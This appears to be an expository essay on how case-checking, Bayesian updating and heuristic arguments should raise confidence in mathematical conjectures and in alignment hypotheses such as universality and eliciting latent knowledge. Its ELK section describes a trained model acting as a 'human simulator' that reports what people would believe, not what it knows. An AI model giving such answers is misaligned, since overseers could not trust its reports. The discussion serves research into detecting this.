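# How much heuristic and empirical support should raise confidence in alignment conjectures

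## Unproved hypotheses and what it means to believe them

A conjecture is a precise, or nearly precise, claim that people believe or use without a proof. Mathematics has many, such as Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from a letter of 1742 and holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved it, but almost no number theorist doubts it. Artificial intelligence research now has conjectures too. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as their developers intend, and interpretability researchers, who try to work out how neural networks compute their outputs, both rely on general claims about networks that nobody has established. Mathematicians have long asked how far evidence short of proof should raise confidence in a conjecture, and their conjectures are at least precisely stated.

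Mathematicians believe some unproved statements more confidently than others. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Gowers (2023) observes that they are extremely confident of Goldbach's conjecture, and just as confident that π is a normal number, meaning that every string of digits appears in its decimal expansion as often as chance would suggest. They think it almost certain that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that computers can quickly check, but not quickly find, the answers to some problems. They are less sure that factoring large numbers is hard. Gowers found them confident, with reservations, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about the distribution of the primes, and personally gave it at least a 90% chance of being true.

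These gradings matter because mathematicians have to decide what to spend months working on. To prove that P implies Q, they often guess an intermediate statement R and try to prove that P implies R and that R implies Q. A bad guess can take up a lot of time, though the work isn't always wasted. Gowers spent a long time trying to prove a statement about Banach spaces that turned out to be false, but he found some of the ideas extremely useful elsewhere. Alignment researchers face the same decisions with less to go on, because their claims are vaguer and their evidence is more recent.

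### Three hypotheses about neural networks

The first is universality, the hypothesis that different neural networks learn the same features or the same algorithms. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output). In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) stated the hypothesis as "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". A circuit is a small set of features and the weights that connect them. They had found neurons that respond to curves in several image-recognition networks of different design, but they called this evidence anecdotal.

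The second hypothesis concerns eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, which may differ from what people would believe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate it with an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what the security camera will show. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the camera picture looks fine, but the model may have predicted that picture by working out that a swap would occur. The goal is to train a direct translator, their term for a system that answers "Is the diamond still there?" from its own understanding. The danger is that training produces a human simulator instead, which answers as a person watching the video would. The two give the same answers to every question for which people can supply reliable training answers. The hypothesis is that ELK has a solution despite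 this.

The third hypothesis is that every surprising behaviour of a neural network has an explanation in the network's structure. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* defends a version of it modelled on Gowers's no-coincidence principle, the claim that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. In the center's version, the surprising fact is that a trained network performs its task far better than a random network would, and the explanation need not be one a person could follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the stronger claim that networks contain explanations people can extract and understand. They argue that a conjecture of this kind, their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", is a precondition of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain networks through their internal causes.

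People hold these claims in different ways. Researchers assume a working hypothesis so that they can proceed, whether or not anyone thinks it probable, and Olah and colleagues offered universality largely as a hypothesis of this kind. They saw value in stating a strong claim even if it proved false, and cited Theodor Schwann, the founder of cell theory. Two of his three claims about cells lasted, while the third was badly wrong. Christiano and colleagues were optimistic, but they forecast that within a year they would be well on the way either to solving the problem or to understanding what makes it difficult. Someone could accept that forecast and still think ELK unsolvable. The Alignment Research Center comes closest to plain belief. It writes that if its conjecture is false, it may lose faith that networks are explainable and change its research direction.

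### All, some and most

Whether evidence can prove or refute a claim depends on the claim's logical form. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, so a single counterexample would refute it, but no finite number of confirmed cases can prove it.

Claims that a method exists work the other way round, because a single example can prove them. One fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would show that P = NP. Half a century of failure to find such an algorithm has reasonably made people doubt that it exists, but no number of failures can refute the claim. Refuting it would take an argument that covers every possible algorithm.

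A claim about most cases is a claim about a rate. If someone says that most vision networks contain curve detectors, a network without them lowers the rate slightly but does not refute the claim. Such a claim also has little content until its author specifies which networks count and what share of them is "most".

The ELK hypothesis says that there is a training strategy that yields honest answers however the model represents the world. It is an existence claim, but the strategy has to work in all cases. Christiano and colleagues work on it through a game with the same structure. A "builder" proposes a strategy, and a "breaker" looks for a conceivable model on which it would fail. One such model is enough to refute the strategy, but the hypothesis is unaffected and the builder tries again. One success would prove the hypothesis, but success is harder than that may suggest, because getting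 honest answers from one model in one laboratory wouldn't show that the strategy works on every model.

Refuting the hypothesis would take a theorem about strategies in general. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves one for a large class of strategies, those that train on feedback based only on the model's behaviour. No such strategy is certain to produce an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem doesn't rule out strategies that look inside the network, or strategies that usually work but aren't certain to.

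The hypothesis about explanations reads like a claim about all cases, but an exception to it would be unusually hard to demonstrate. Goldbach's conjecture also asserts that something exists for each even number, namely a pair of primes that add up to it, but those primes are smaller than the number, so a computer can check every candidate pair and establish that none works. Nobody can search all explanations, so when researchers fail to explain some behaviour of a network, there may be no explanation or they may not have found it. The center's formal conjecture, which concerns a type of logic circuit, addresses this by limiting the length of the explanation. It combines all three forms: there exists a fast checking program such that, for every circuit with a certain surprising property, some short string of advice makes the program accept, while for 99% of random circuits no string does.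 *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) restates this for neural networks with the same three clauses and takes no position on whether it is true.

The Alignment Research Center points out that replacing the 99% with 100% would make the conjecture about circuits equivalent to NP = coNP. That is the statement that whenever "yes" answers to a type of question have short, quickly checkable proofs, "no" answers have them too. Gowers treats it as an extraordinary thing to have to accept. Summarizing the conjecture as "the checker accepts the structured circuits and rejects the random ones" leaves out the percentage, so it does not distinguish the two versions.

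Universality is the most prone to this kind of slippage, because its standard statement has no "all" or "most" in it. Olah and colleagues discuss what would follow if it were true "in the strongest sense", "broadly true" or "mostly false". If it were true in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a single periodic table of visual features that applied to every model. Their evidence was that a few simple features recurred in a few networks, which supports a much weaker claim.

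More recent results show why it matters whether a hypothesis says "all" or "most". *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compared 30 independently trained networks that all performed a small task perfectly and found that they used different circuits. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* studied how language models compare numbers and found that models in the Qwen family shared a consistent circuit, while models from other families did the job in qualitatively different ways. Yet *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* found that a few hundred features shared between two large vision models were enough to recover 89–98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy. The first two results refute the claim that all networks use the same circuits, but they don't refute the claim that most of what matters is shared, for which they are exceptions to weigh alongside the third result. People who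 defend only the "most" claim make a mistake if they then apply a finding from one network to another without checking, because only the "all" claim would justify that.

### Updating by odds

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. It is often handier to work with odds: a credence of 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

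The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose someone gives an agreed version of universality a credence of 0.2, then looks for curve detectors in a network that nobody has examined. Using invented numbers, say the search would succeed with probability 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.3 if it is false. A success has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3 = 3, so the odds go from 1:4 to 3:4 and the credence rises to about 0.43. A failure has a ratio of 0.1/0.7, or one seventh, so the odds drop to 1:28 and the credence falls to about 0.03. The success raises the credence only modestly because it had a 0.3 chance of happening even if the hypothesis were false.

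George Pólya, a Hungarian mathematician, worked out much of this for mathematics in 1954, mostly without numbers. His basic rule is that if A implies B, and B turns out to be true, then A becomes more credible, and much more so if B was improbable in itself. Gowers derives the rule from Bayes' formula. Since A guarantees B, the likelihood ratio, which multiplies the odds of A, is 1 divided by the probability that B would have held if A were false. A probability of 0.9 gives a ratio of about 1.1, which barely changes the odds, while 0.01 gives a ratio of 100.

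Background knowledge affects that probability. Anyone who knows how plentiful primes are would expect 10,000,000 to be the sum of two primes whether or not Goldbach's conjecture is true, so finding such a pair should barely raise their confidence in the conjecture. To someone who thinks large primes are rare, the same pair looks like striking support. Pólya accordingly held that evidence moves everyone's belief in the same direction, but that the size of the change may vary from one expert to the next.

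Under Pólya's rule, verifying a consequence of a conjecture makes the conjecture more credible. This holds when the consequence is all that one learns, which is seldom the case in real research. Otherwise, the conjecture can become less credible, as in a small example from David Corfield's *Bayesianism in Mathematics* (2001). Any number divisible by 4 is even. Someone who learns that an unknown number is either 2 or 6 learns that it is even, but also that it isn't divisible by 4.

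Pólya distrusted numerical versions of his rules partly because of a mistake, recounted by Corfield, that the odds form makes easy to avoid. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where Newton's theory of gravitation had placed it. Pólya calculated the probability of finding a planet so near the predicted spot as 1/180, assuming it could lie anywhere along the path the planets follow across the sky. He used this in Bayes' formula as the overall probability of the discovery. The formula then gave a sensible answer only if scientists' prior credence in Newton's theory was below 1/180, which is absurd for a theory already so well supported. The physicist Edwin Jaynes saw that 1/180 is actually the probability of the discovery on a rival view, that there is one more planet somewhere. Anyone who already trusted Newton's theory expected the planet to be there. A likelihood ratio always depends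 on the alternative, and against this rival the ratio for Newton's theory is 180, so prior odds of 9 to 1 in its favor would become 1,620 to 1.

### How a necessary truth can be probable

Applying any of this to mathematics is odd. Goldbach's conjecture is either true in all circumstances or false in all circumstances, and chance plays no part in which. In standard probability theory, if A entails B, then B is at least as probable as A. Every theorem follows from the axioms, so an ideal Bayesian is at least as confident of every theorem as of the axioms, including theorems that nobody has proved yet. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. Such a reasoner would not need Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and would learn nothing from checking cases.

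Corfield concludes that the assumption of logical omniscience should be dropped. The example is a bet on the trillionth decimal digit of π, which nobody had computed in 2001. It was surely reasonable to prefer a bet that the digit was between 0 and 8 to a bet, at the same odds, that it was 9. But the digit can be calculated from a formula for π that mathematicians have long accepted, so an omniscient reasoner would have given one of those bets probability 1 and the other 0. The usual defence of omniscience is that a person who offers different odds on logically equivalent statements can lose money for certain to a clever opponent. Corfield replies that such a person loses because the opponent knows more, as also happens in bets on elections, and that this does not make the person irrational.

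Corfield replaces omniscience with a more modest standard that the philosopher Ian Hacking described in 1967. People may give a non-zero probability to anything they do not know to be false, and they may know two premises without yet having put them together. If they notice that A entails B, they should be at least as confident of B as of A. They should also think or calculate further when doing so takes little effort. It is foolish, for example, to bet on a digit that they could find by pressing a key on the computer on their desk. This is a believable picture of a working researcher, but it is permissive. As Corfield admits, it does not require the probability of a 9 to be one tenth.

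Franklin (2020), in *Bayesian perspectives on mathematical practice*, prefers the stricter view that how strongly evidence supports a conclusion is a matter of logic and the same for everyone. This sharpens the puzzle, because evidence that already entails a conclusion ought to support it completely. Franklin answers that two statements can have more than one logical relation at once. Before the Greeks developed geometry, people could argue that the next equilateral triangle would have equal angles because every one measured so far had. Geometry later showed that equal sides entail equal angles, but the older argument remained as good as before. There had been two arguments from the evidence to the conclusion, and people had known only one. That seems right about the triangles, but it is less clear how the usual probability calculus, which allows only one probability for a conclusion given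 the evidence, can represent both arguments. Franklin puts little weight on exact numbers in any case.

Paseau (2023), in *Non-deductive justification in mathematics*, takes no position on whether mathematical evidence is Bayesian, but gives similar advice that a conjecture gains more support from its confirmed consequences when they are numerous, varied, independent of one another and close in strength to the conjecture itself. So when the inputs are guesses, a likelihood ratio is best read as a way to keep the reasoning consistent rather than as a measurement.

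Gowers asks what the probabilities describe. To get a number that nobody had picked for its properties, Gowers added five digits from the middle of 2<sup>1200</sup> to 1,000,000. About 7% of the numbers in that range are prime, so before checking it was reasonable to give this one a 7% chance of being prime. (It was 1,006,441, which is prime.) The 7% describes a class of numbers chosen in similarly arbitrary ways, and the class depends on what one knows. If Gowers had used the last five digits instead, the number would have been even and would have had no chance of being prime.

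Gowers proposes that credence in a conjecture works the same way, except that the class consists of possible reasons. If Goldbach's conjecture failed at some enormous number, that would be very strange, and by the no-coincidence principle there would be a reason for it. Calling the conjecture almost certainly true means that such reasons hardly ever exist. That judgement can be sound about the class and still wrong about this case, as can a bet against the primality of 1,006,441.

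The proposal works best when the class already contains many known cases. Mathematicians have studied the primes for centuries and are familiar with the sorts of reasons that patterns in them break down. For a claim such as universality, it is hard even to say what the class should be. It might consist of other generalisations from a handful of networks, but few of those are old enough for anyone to have counted how many held up.

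## Checked cases: what a long run of confirmations shows

The simplest evidence for a claim about all numbers is that it holds for every number anyone has tried. Enumerative induction is the step from "every case checked has this property" to "every case has it". People rely on it all the time outside mathematics. Mathematicians check cases too, but they have seen long runs of confirmations end in an exception. Two of these failures are instructive because mathematicians now understand why the exceptions took so long to appear.

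### Pólya's conjecture

In 1919 Pólya noticed a pattern in how many prime factors numbers have, counting repeats, so that 10 = 2 × 5 has two and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. Under this pattern, at least half the numbers from 1 to n have an odd count, for any n from 2 onwards. Among the numbers from 1 to 10, for example, exactly half (2, 3, 5, 7 and 8) have an odd count.

According to Baker's *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics* (2024), Pólya saw the pattern hold up to 100, extended the calculation to 1,500, and then conjectured in print that it always holds. *Oscillation results for the summatory functions of fake mu's* (2024) treats the name "Pólya's conjecture" as a common mistake, since Pólya only asked whether the pattern always holds. An informal argument also supported the pattern. Every prime has an odd count of prime factors, and other numbers seem equally likely to have an odd or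 even count, so odd counts should predominate.

Mathematicians track the pattern with a running total, L(n), which goes down by 1 for each number with an odd count and up by 1 for each number with an even count. The conjecture is that L(n) is never positive for n ≥ 2. *A note on Pólya's observation concerning Liouville's function* (Brent and van de Lune, 2011) gives most of the later history. D. H. Lehmer checked up to 600,000 in 1956 and found no exception. In 1958 C. B. Haselgrove proved the conjecture false, but did not produce a counterexample. Haselgrove's calculation indicated that one might be found near 1.8 × 10<sup>361</sup>, far too large a number for anyone to compute L.

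Lehman (1960), in *On Liouville's Function*, found a counterexample. Lehman had already confirmed the pattern up to 1,000,000 and estimated that checking every number up to a billion would take at least 1,000 hours on the IBM 704 computer. So Lehman used a formula to predict where L might be unusually high, chose a region near 905 million, and calculated L for one number at a time, at about 16 minutes each. The first six values were negative, but the seventh, at 906,400,000, was +708. Lehman then worked back to an exception at 906,180,359, and in 1980 M. Tanaka found the smallest one, 906,150,257, where the odd counts fall behind by one.

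Exceptions are rare even beyond that point. A search up to 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> found none outside the group that Tanaka had identified. Brent and van de Lune also report a calculation showing that, under some plausible assumptions, L(n) is negative for about 99.988% of numbers when every tenfold range is weighted equally. With this weighting, the numbers from 1,000 to 10,000 count as much as those from 10,000 to 100,000.

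### The prime count and the logarithmic integral

The other belief concerned π(x), the number of primes up to x. Carl Friedrich Gauss noticed that primes near a number t have a density of about 1/ln t, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up that density from 0 to x gives the logarithmic integral, li(x), which is a very good estimate of π(x) but seems always to be slightly too high. For instance, there are four primes up to 10, while li(10) is about 6.2.

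Gauss checked that li(x) was larger than π(x) for x up to 3,000,000, and computers have since confirmed this up to 10<sup>19</sup>, as Revers (2025) recounts in *New bounds in R.S. Lehman's estimates for the difference π(x) − li(x)*. Mathematicians long expected it to hold for all x. *A new bound for the smallest x with π(x) > li(x)* describes the numerical evidence available in 1914 as "overwhelming", but that year J. E. Littlewood proved that π(x) − li(x) changes sign infinitely often.

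Littlewood's proof did not indicate where the first change happens. In 1933 Stanley Skewes showed that it comes before 10<sup>10<sup>10<sup>34</sup></sup></sup>, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, which remains unproved. In 1955 he dropped the assumption, which raised the last exponent from 34 to 964. Both bounds are known as Skewes's number. Lehman lowered the bound to about 10<sup>1165</sup> in 1966, and in 2000 Carter Bays and Richard Hudson found a change near 1.4 × 10<sup>316</sup>.

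Nobody has proved that this crossing is the first. Revers lists thirteen earlier places where π(x) comes close to overtaking li(x), the lowest near 10<sup>42</sup>, and thinks it would be very difficult to prove that no crossing occurs at any of them. The refutation also lacks a specific counterexample like the one Lehman found for Pólya's conjecture. According to *New bounds for the prime counting function π(x)* (2014), no specific x with π(x) > li(x) was known at the time.

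### Why the exceptions came so late

Granville and Martin, in *Prime Number Races*, explain the delay with a formula that goes back to Bernhard Riemann. It divides the lead of li(x) by √x/ln x, which is roughly how large that lead tends to be:

(li(x) − π(x)) ÷ (√x/ln x) ≈ 1 + 2 × the sum of sin(γ ln x)/γ

The sum runs over an infinite list of fixed numbers γ, which come from the points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. The list starts with 14.13 and 21.02. Each γ contributes a wave, and larger γ give smaller waves.

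The 1 on the right always favors li(x), so an exception occurs only when the waves add up to less than −1. The largest wave can contribute at most 0.14 in either direction and the next about 0.10. Even if the first twenty all reached their lowest points at once, their sum would still be just above −1. An exception therefore requires a great many waves to be low at the same time, which happens sooner or later if their frequencies are unrelated to one another.

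The crossing comes late because the waves depend on ln x, which grows very slowly. The slowest wave completes one cycle each time x increases by about 56%, so checking every number up to 10<sup>19</sup> covers fewer than 100 of its cycles, while the crossing near 10<sup>316</sup> comes after more than 1,600. Neighbouring cases are almost copies of one another, so ten billion billion checked cases provide far less evidence than the same number of independent cases would.

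Littlewood's theorem guarantees that the scaled difference infinitely often reaches at least some constant times ln ln ln x in each direction, but this bound also grows very slowly. The triple logarithm is 0.99 at Gauss's limit of 3,000,000, 1.33 at 10<sup>19</sup>, and only 1.89 at 10<sup>316</sup>.

The raw figures are easy to misread. In this table, the second column comes from Granville and Martin, and the third is the second divided by √x/ln x.

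| x | Gauss's estimate minus the true count | Divided by √x/ln x |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>8</sup> | 753 | 1.39 |
| 10<sup>10</sup> | 3,103 | 0.71 |
| 10<sup>14</sup> | 314,889 | 1.02 |
| 10<sup>19</sup> | 99,877,774 | 1.38 |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 1,932,355,207 | 0.98 |

The belief fails as soon as the value in the third column drops below 0, and that value fluctuates around 1 with no upward trend. The second column alone makes the belief seem increasingly safe because the lead keeps growing.

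Pólya's conjecture failed in much the same way. The ratio L(n)/√n is roughly a constant, about −0.68, plus waves built from the same γ. From Lehman's values, the ratio is −0.66 at 200,000, −1.04 at 600,000 and −0.53 at 1,000,000. Again it wandered and had no tendency to move away from zero.

A theoretical warning came well before the disproof, in 1942, when A. E. Ingham showed that if Pólya's conjecture were true, some of the numbers γ would have to satisfy an exact linear equation with whole-number coefficients. Nobody knew of any reason such an equation should exist. Without one, the waves will at some point come as close as you like to any alignment, including those that make L positive. Humphries (2011), in *The Distribution of Weighted Sums of the Liouville Function and Pólya's Conjecture*, therefore describes Haselgrove's disproof as no great surprise. Lehmer's 600,000 confirmations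 of 1956 should have added little confidence for anyone who knew Ingham's result. A long run of confirmations was quite likely even if the waves were going to line up eventually, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

Still, without a calculation, the mechanism gives little idea of when the first exception will come. Granville and Martin discuss other contests between groups of primes that follow formulas of the same type. Primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 lead those that leave 1 until 26,861, when they briefly lose the lead. Primes that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 lead those that leave 1 until 608,981,813,029, as Bays and Hudson discovered in 1976. Together with the two main cases, these contests show that the same kind of mechanism can produce first known exceptions with 5, 9, 12 and 317 digits.

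### Do small numbers carry any weight?

Philosophers disagree about how strongly checked cases support a general claim in arithmetic. Paseau (2021), in *Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias*, traces the doubts to Gottlob Frege, who argued in 1884 that numbers are poorly suited to induction. In ordinary inductions one place or moment is as good as another, but Frege wrote that a number's position in the series is not "a matter of indifference like position in space".

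Alan Baker developed this into an argument in 2007. A number is "minute" if people could write it down in ordinary decimal notation, with exponents allowed but not exponents of exponents. Every number anyone will ever check is minute, but infinitely many numbers are not. A number's size affects its properties. For example, every number between 200 and 300 has at most eight prime factors, while 10<sup>10</sup> has twenty. So any sample of checked numbers is biased, and Baker concluded that checking cases neither does nor should raise confidence in a claim about all numbers.

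The two failures support Baker's premise that size matters, but not Baker's boundary between minute numbers and larger ones. Both claims fail among the minute numbers, since 10<sup>316</sup> is easy to write down. Baker had one possible example of a pattern that holds for all minute numbers and then breaks, but it relied on the larger of Skewes's two bounds. Later authors proved much lower bounds, and Baker now acknowledges that these rule out the example.

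Checking cases still provides some evidence. The claim that every odd number is either prime or a perfect square holds up to 13 but fails at 15. Many false claims fail this early, so a claim that holds up to 1,000 has passed a test that would have eliminated them. Gowers similarly objects to Baker that the smallness of the checked numbers matters only if there is some reason to think they are unrepresentative, which varies from problem to problem. If a simple quantity associated with networks of n points had a maximum of n − 1 for every n up to 10, Gowers might find that very convincing, because anything more complicated would probably have shown up by then.

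Gowers also distinguishes patterns that end late from patterns that start late. The number e<sup>π√163</sup> looks like a whole number for twelve decimal places but isn't one, because it equals 640,320<sup>3</sup> + 744 plus some extremely small terms. A pattern that starts late would be something like a bias that first appears in the digits of π after trillions of digits without one. Gowers finds it much harder to imagine a reason for that. Pólya's conjecture and the belief about li(x) are both patterns that ended late, like e<sup>π√163</sup>, and each had a definite reason to last a long time and then break.

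Paseau distinguishes three worries that people who distrust small samples may have, using the example of a vaccine tested only on children under ten. A comparative sceptic thinks the older the participants, the better the evidence. Someone who objects specifically to smallness thinks young children are a special case, so testing adults in their thirties would be better, but testing adults in their forties would be no better than that. A sceptic about representativeness thinks any single age group is a poor sample and wants a spread of ages.

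The third position fits the two failures best. A sample should cover a spread of sizes measured by ln x, because the waves move on that scale. Larger numbers are not reliably more revealing. A sample taken entirely from around 10<sup>11</sup> would have confirmed Pólya's conjecture every time, although the exceptions near 906 million are smaller. There is also no boundary beyond which numbers become informative, because li(x) exceeds the prime count for every number anyone has checked. Paseau also prefers the third position, on the basis of a separate argument about probabilities.

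By 2024 Baker had changed position. Baker now argues that checked numbers are still a biased sample, but that the bias makes them better evidence because small numbers provide a more severe test. A severe test is one that a claim would probably fail if it were false. If you want to know whether any human can exceed some limit of strength, 1,000 professional athletes are a much better sample than 1,000 people chosen at random, even though the sample is biased.

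Baker treats the numbers up to 1,000 as the athletes because they are unusually varied. Squares, primes and Fibonacci numbers are all more common among them than among larger numbers. The smallest examples of a property are mostly up to 1,000 too, and general claims often fail for these. Goldbach's conjecture, for instance, has to exclude 2. The range also contains rare combinations of properties, such as 144, which is the only number apart from 0 and 1 that is both a square and a Fibonacci number. If a large number is a counterexample to a claim because of some property it has, there is a good chance that a small number with the same property is also a counterexample.

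This is persuasive for claims about individual numbers, but both of the failed claims are about running totals. Whether L(n) is positive depends on all the numbers up to n, and whether n itself is a square or a prime makes little difference. The first thousand numbers may include many unusual ones, but the waves have little chance to line up in that range, so checking it is not a severe test.

Baker responds to the example of Pólya's conjecture by pointing out that evidence can support a claim that turns out to be false. Baker claims only that small cases give *some* support, enough perhaps to justify looking for a proof. Baker also makes an exception for claims that are more likely to fail for larger numbers, such as the claim that no number is the sum of two cubes in three different ways, which first fails at 87,539,319. This exception could be stretched to cover running totals, but mathematicians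 needed the theory of the waves to see that it should, and could not have known this from Pólya's table of 1,500 values alone.

### How fast should confidence grow?

Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for this kind of problem around the end of the eighteenth century. Suppose there are N cases in total, and that before checking any of them you regard every possible number of successes, from 0 to N, as equally likely. After n successes in a row, the probability that the next case also succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To get the probability that all the remaining cases succeed, multiply the probabilities for each step:

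(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × N/(N + 1) = (n + 1)/(N + 1)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, Pólya's 1,500 successes give the next case a probability of 1,501/1,502, or 99.93%. When the probabilities for successive cases are multiplied together, almost all the terms cancel, and the probability that the pattern holds for the first billion numbers is 1,501 divided by 1,000,000,001, or about 0.0000015. This probability tends to 0 as the range grows without limit, so under this rule no number of successes could give any confidence in a claim about all numbers.

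The problem is that Laplace's rule starts by treating every number of successes among N cases as equally likely. The claim that all N succeed then has a prior probability of 1/(N + 1), which is 0 when N is infinite. Paseau explains that, more generally, a credence in the whole claim is the product of infinitely many probabilities, each the probability that the next number conforms given that all the earlier ones did. If those probabilities stay constant below 1 or fall, the product is 0. So anyone who gives the claim any credence must, on the whole, consider later cases more likely to conform than earlier ones. Under Laplace's rule the probabilities rise towards 1, but too slowly to keep the product above 0.

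Paseau gives an example of a prior in which they rise fast enough. It starts with a credence of 0.71 in the general claim, and it follows that three successful checks would raise this to 0.99. A reasoner with that prior would have been almost certain of Pólya's conjecture after checking three numbers. The prior is consistent, but it is plainly a bad guide here, because the conjecture is false.

A more natural repair gives "there are no exceptions" its own share of the prior, say one half, and spreads the other half evenly over all possible success rates. If the claim is false, a run of n successes then has a probability of 1/(n + 1), so n successes give odds of n + 1 to 1 in its favour. Pólya's conjecture is false, but his check would have given it odds of 1,501 to 1, and Lehman's check to a million would have given it odds of 1,000,001 to 1.

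These odds are so high because the calculation assumes that an exception is equally likely to turn up at any number checked. For the prime count and for L(n), exceptions depend on terms that oscillate with ln x. Under a prior that reflects this, the strength of the evidence should depend on how many digits the checks have reached. Suppose, purely for illustration, that if the claim is false, the chance of no exception below 10<sup>d</sup> is 1/d. If the claim is true, that chance is 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore d, so a check up to 10<sup>d</sup> that finds no exception turns even prior odds into odds of d to 1 in favor of the claim.

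| Checked up to | Odds if exceptions turn up evenly | Odds if the chance of none below 10<sup>d</sup> is 1/d |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1,501 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 10<sup>6</sup> | 1,000,001 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| 10<sup>18</sup> | about 10<sup>18</sup> to 1 | 18 to 1 |

In the last column, increasing the number of checked cases from 10<sup>6</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> only triples the odds, raising the credence from 0.86 to 0.95. Reaching odds of 99 to 1 would require checking every number up to 10<sup>99</sup>, which is physically impossible. The two columns use the same evidence and prior odds, and differ only in the assumption about how false claims fail.

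The 1/d is invented, and nobody has a random sample of false conjectures from which to estimate the true figure. The well-known late failures aren't a random sample, because people remember them for being late. Whatever the exact formula, if one in twenty false claims of the relevant kind would survive every check anyone could ever carry out, checking alone can never produce a likelihood ratio above 20. A higher ratio requires some reason to think that a false claim would have failed by now.

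Paseau has a related argument that most of the value of checking must come early. If every new case adds something to a credence that cannot exceed 1, the additions must eventually become tiny, so almost all the support that checking could provide comes from some initial stretch of numbers. This is correct, but it doesn't establish how long the stretch is, and for the belief about li(x) a useful stretch would have had to reach the first crossing. Paseau notes elsewhere that mathematicians seldom have to rely on checked cases alone. They usually know something else about the problem, which they can use to judge whether the early cases are the hard ones.

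### Random samples

Paseau compares two sets of 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> confirmations. The first set is the first 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> cases of a claim about whole numbers. The second is a random sample of angles from the full circle, used to test the claim that sin²θ + cos²θ = 1 for every angle θ. Paseau expects most people with no other knowledge to find the second set more convincing, because a random draw can land anywhere in the range.

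Random sampling also makes it easy to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. If a fraction p of all cases are failures, the probability of seeing none in n independent random draws is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p close to 3/n. So if 300 random cases produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, and with 3,000 cases the limit falls to about 0.1%. "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were higher than the limit, a sample with no failures would turn up less than 5% of the time. The calculation doesn't require a prior or a theory of where the failures are.

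Pólya's conjecture shows how much difference random sampling can make. Lehman's values suggest that most numbers between about 906.2 million and 906.47 million are exceptions, which is roughly one in every 3,700 numbers below a billion. A random sample of about 11,000 numbers below a billion would therefore have had a 95% chance of including an exception, while the first million numbers include none. At 16 minutes per number, Lehman's computer would have needed some 3,000 hours to check the sample, and it was quicker to use theory to choose where to look.

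Even so, the sample would have worked only if someone had chosen a billion as the limit. A random sample of any size from the first 100 million numbers would have found no exceptions, and no one can draw fairly from all the whole numbers, because each would need the same probability and infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to 1. When exceptions are rarer still, even a good choice of range doesn't help. Revers shows that near 1.4 × 10<sup>316</sup> there is a run of more than 4.6 × 10<sup>154</sup> successive numbers for which π(x) is larger than li(x). A random number below that point has about a 3 in 10<sup>162</sup> chance of falling in a run of that length.

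A limit on the failure rate supports a claim about *most* cases but cannot establish one about *all* cases, because exceptions could still occur at any rate below 3/n. The limit also applies only to the population sampled. If 300 prompts drawn at random from a language model's ordinary use produce no harmful answers, the 1% limit applies to ordinary use but not to prompts written to make the model misbehave.

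## Heuristic arguments: when a model predicts the numbers

A long run of confirmations is hard to interpret without some idea of how a false claim would fail. For many conjectures about primes, mathematicians get that idea from a heuristic argument, which derives a prediction from plausible but unproved assumptions. With a good one, they can estimate how many exceptions to expect and roughly where. A heuristic argument may also suggest that a conjecture is false when every checked case supports it, as happened with the Mertens conjecture, which was later disproved.

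### The presumption of independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes the assumption behind most heuristic arguments. If you have estimates for the probabilities of two events and know nothing about how they are related, you multiply the estimates to get the probability that both occur, and you revise the result if you later notice a connection.

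The main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability about 1/(ln N)<sup>2</sup>, so there should be about N/(ln N)<sup>2</sup> pairs up to N. For N = 1,000,000 that is about 5,200, an estimate that doesn't require looking at a list of twin primes. The estimate grows without limit as N does, which suggests that there are infinitely many twin primes.

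The same calculation predicts about 5,200 pairs of primes that differ by 1, but there is only one, 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues use this example to separate two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance, since a range where you expect one twin pair may contain none or three. The second is defeasibility, the possibility that someone will notice a connection that changes the estimate completely. A heuristic argument's probabilities cover only chance. For primes that differ by 1, the argument gives a probability of 1 to the false claim that there are infinitely many such pairs.

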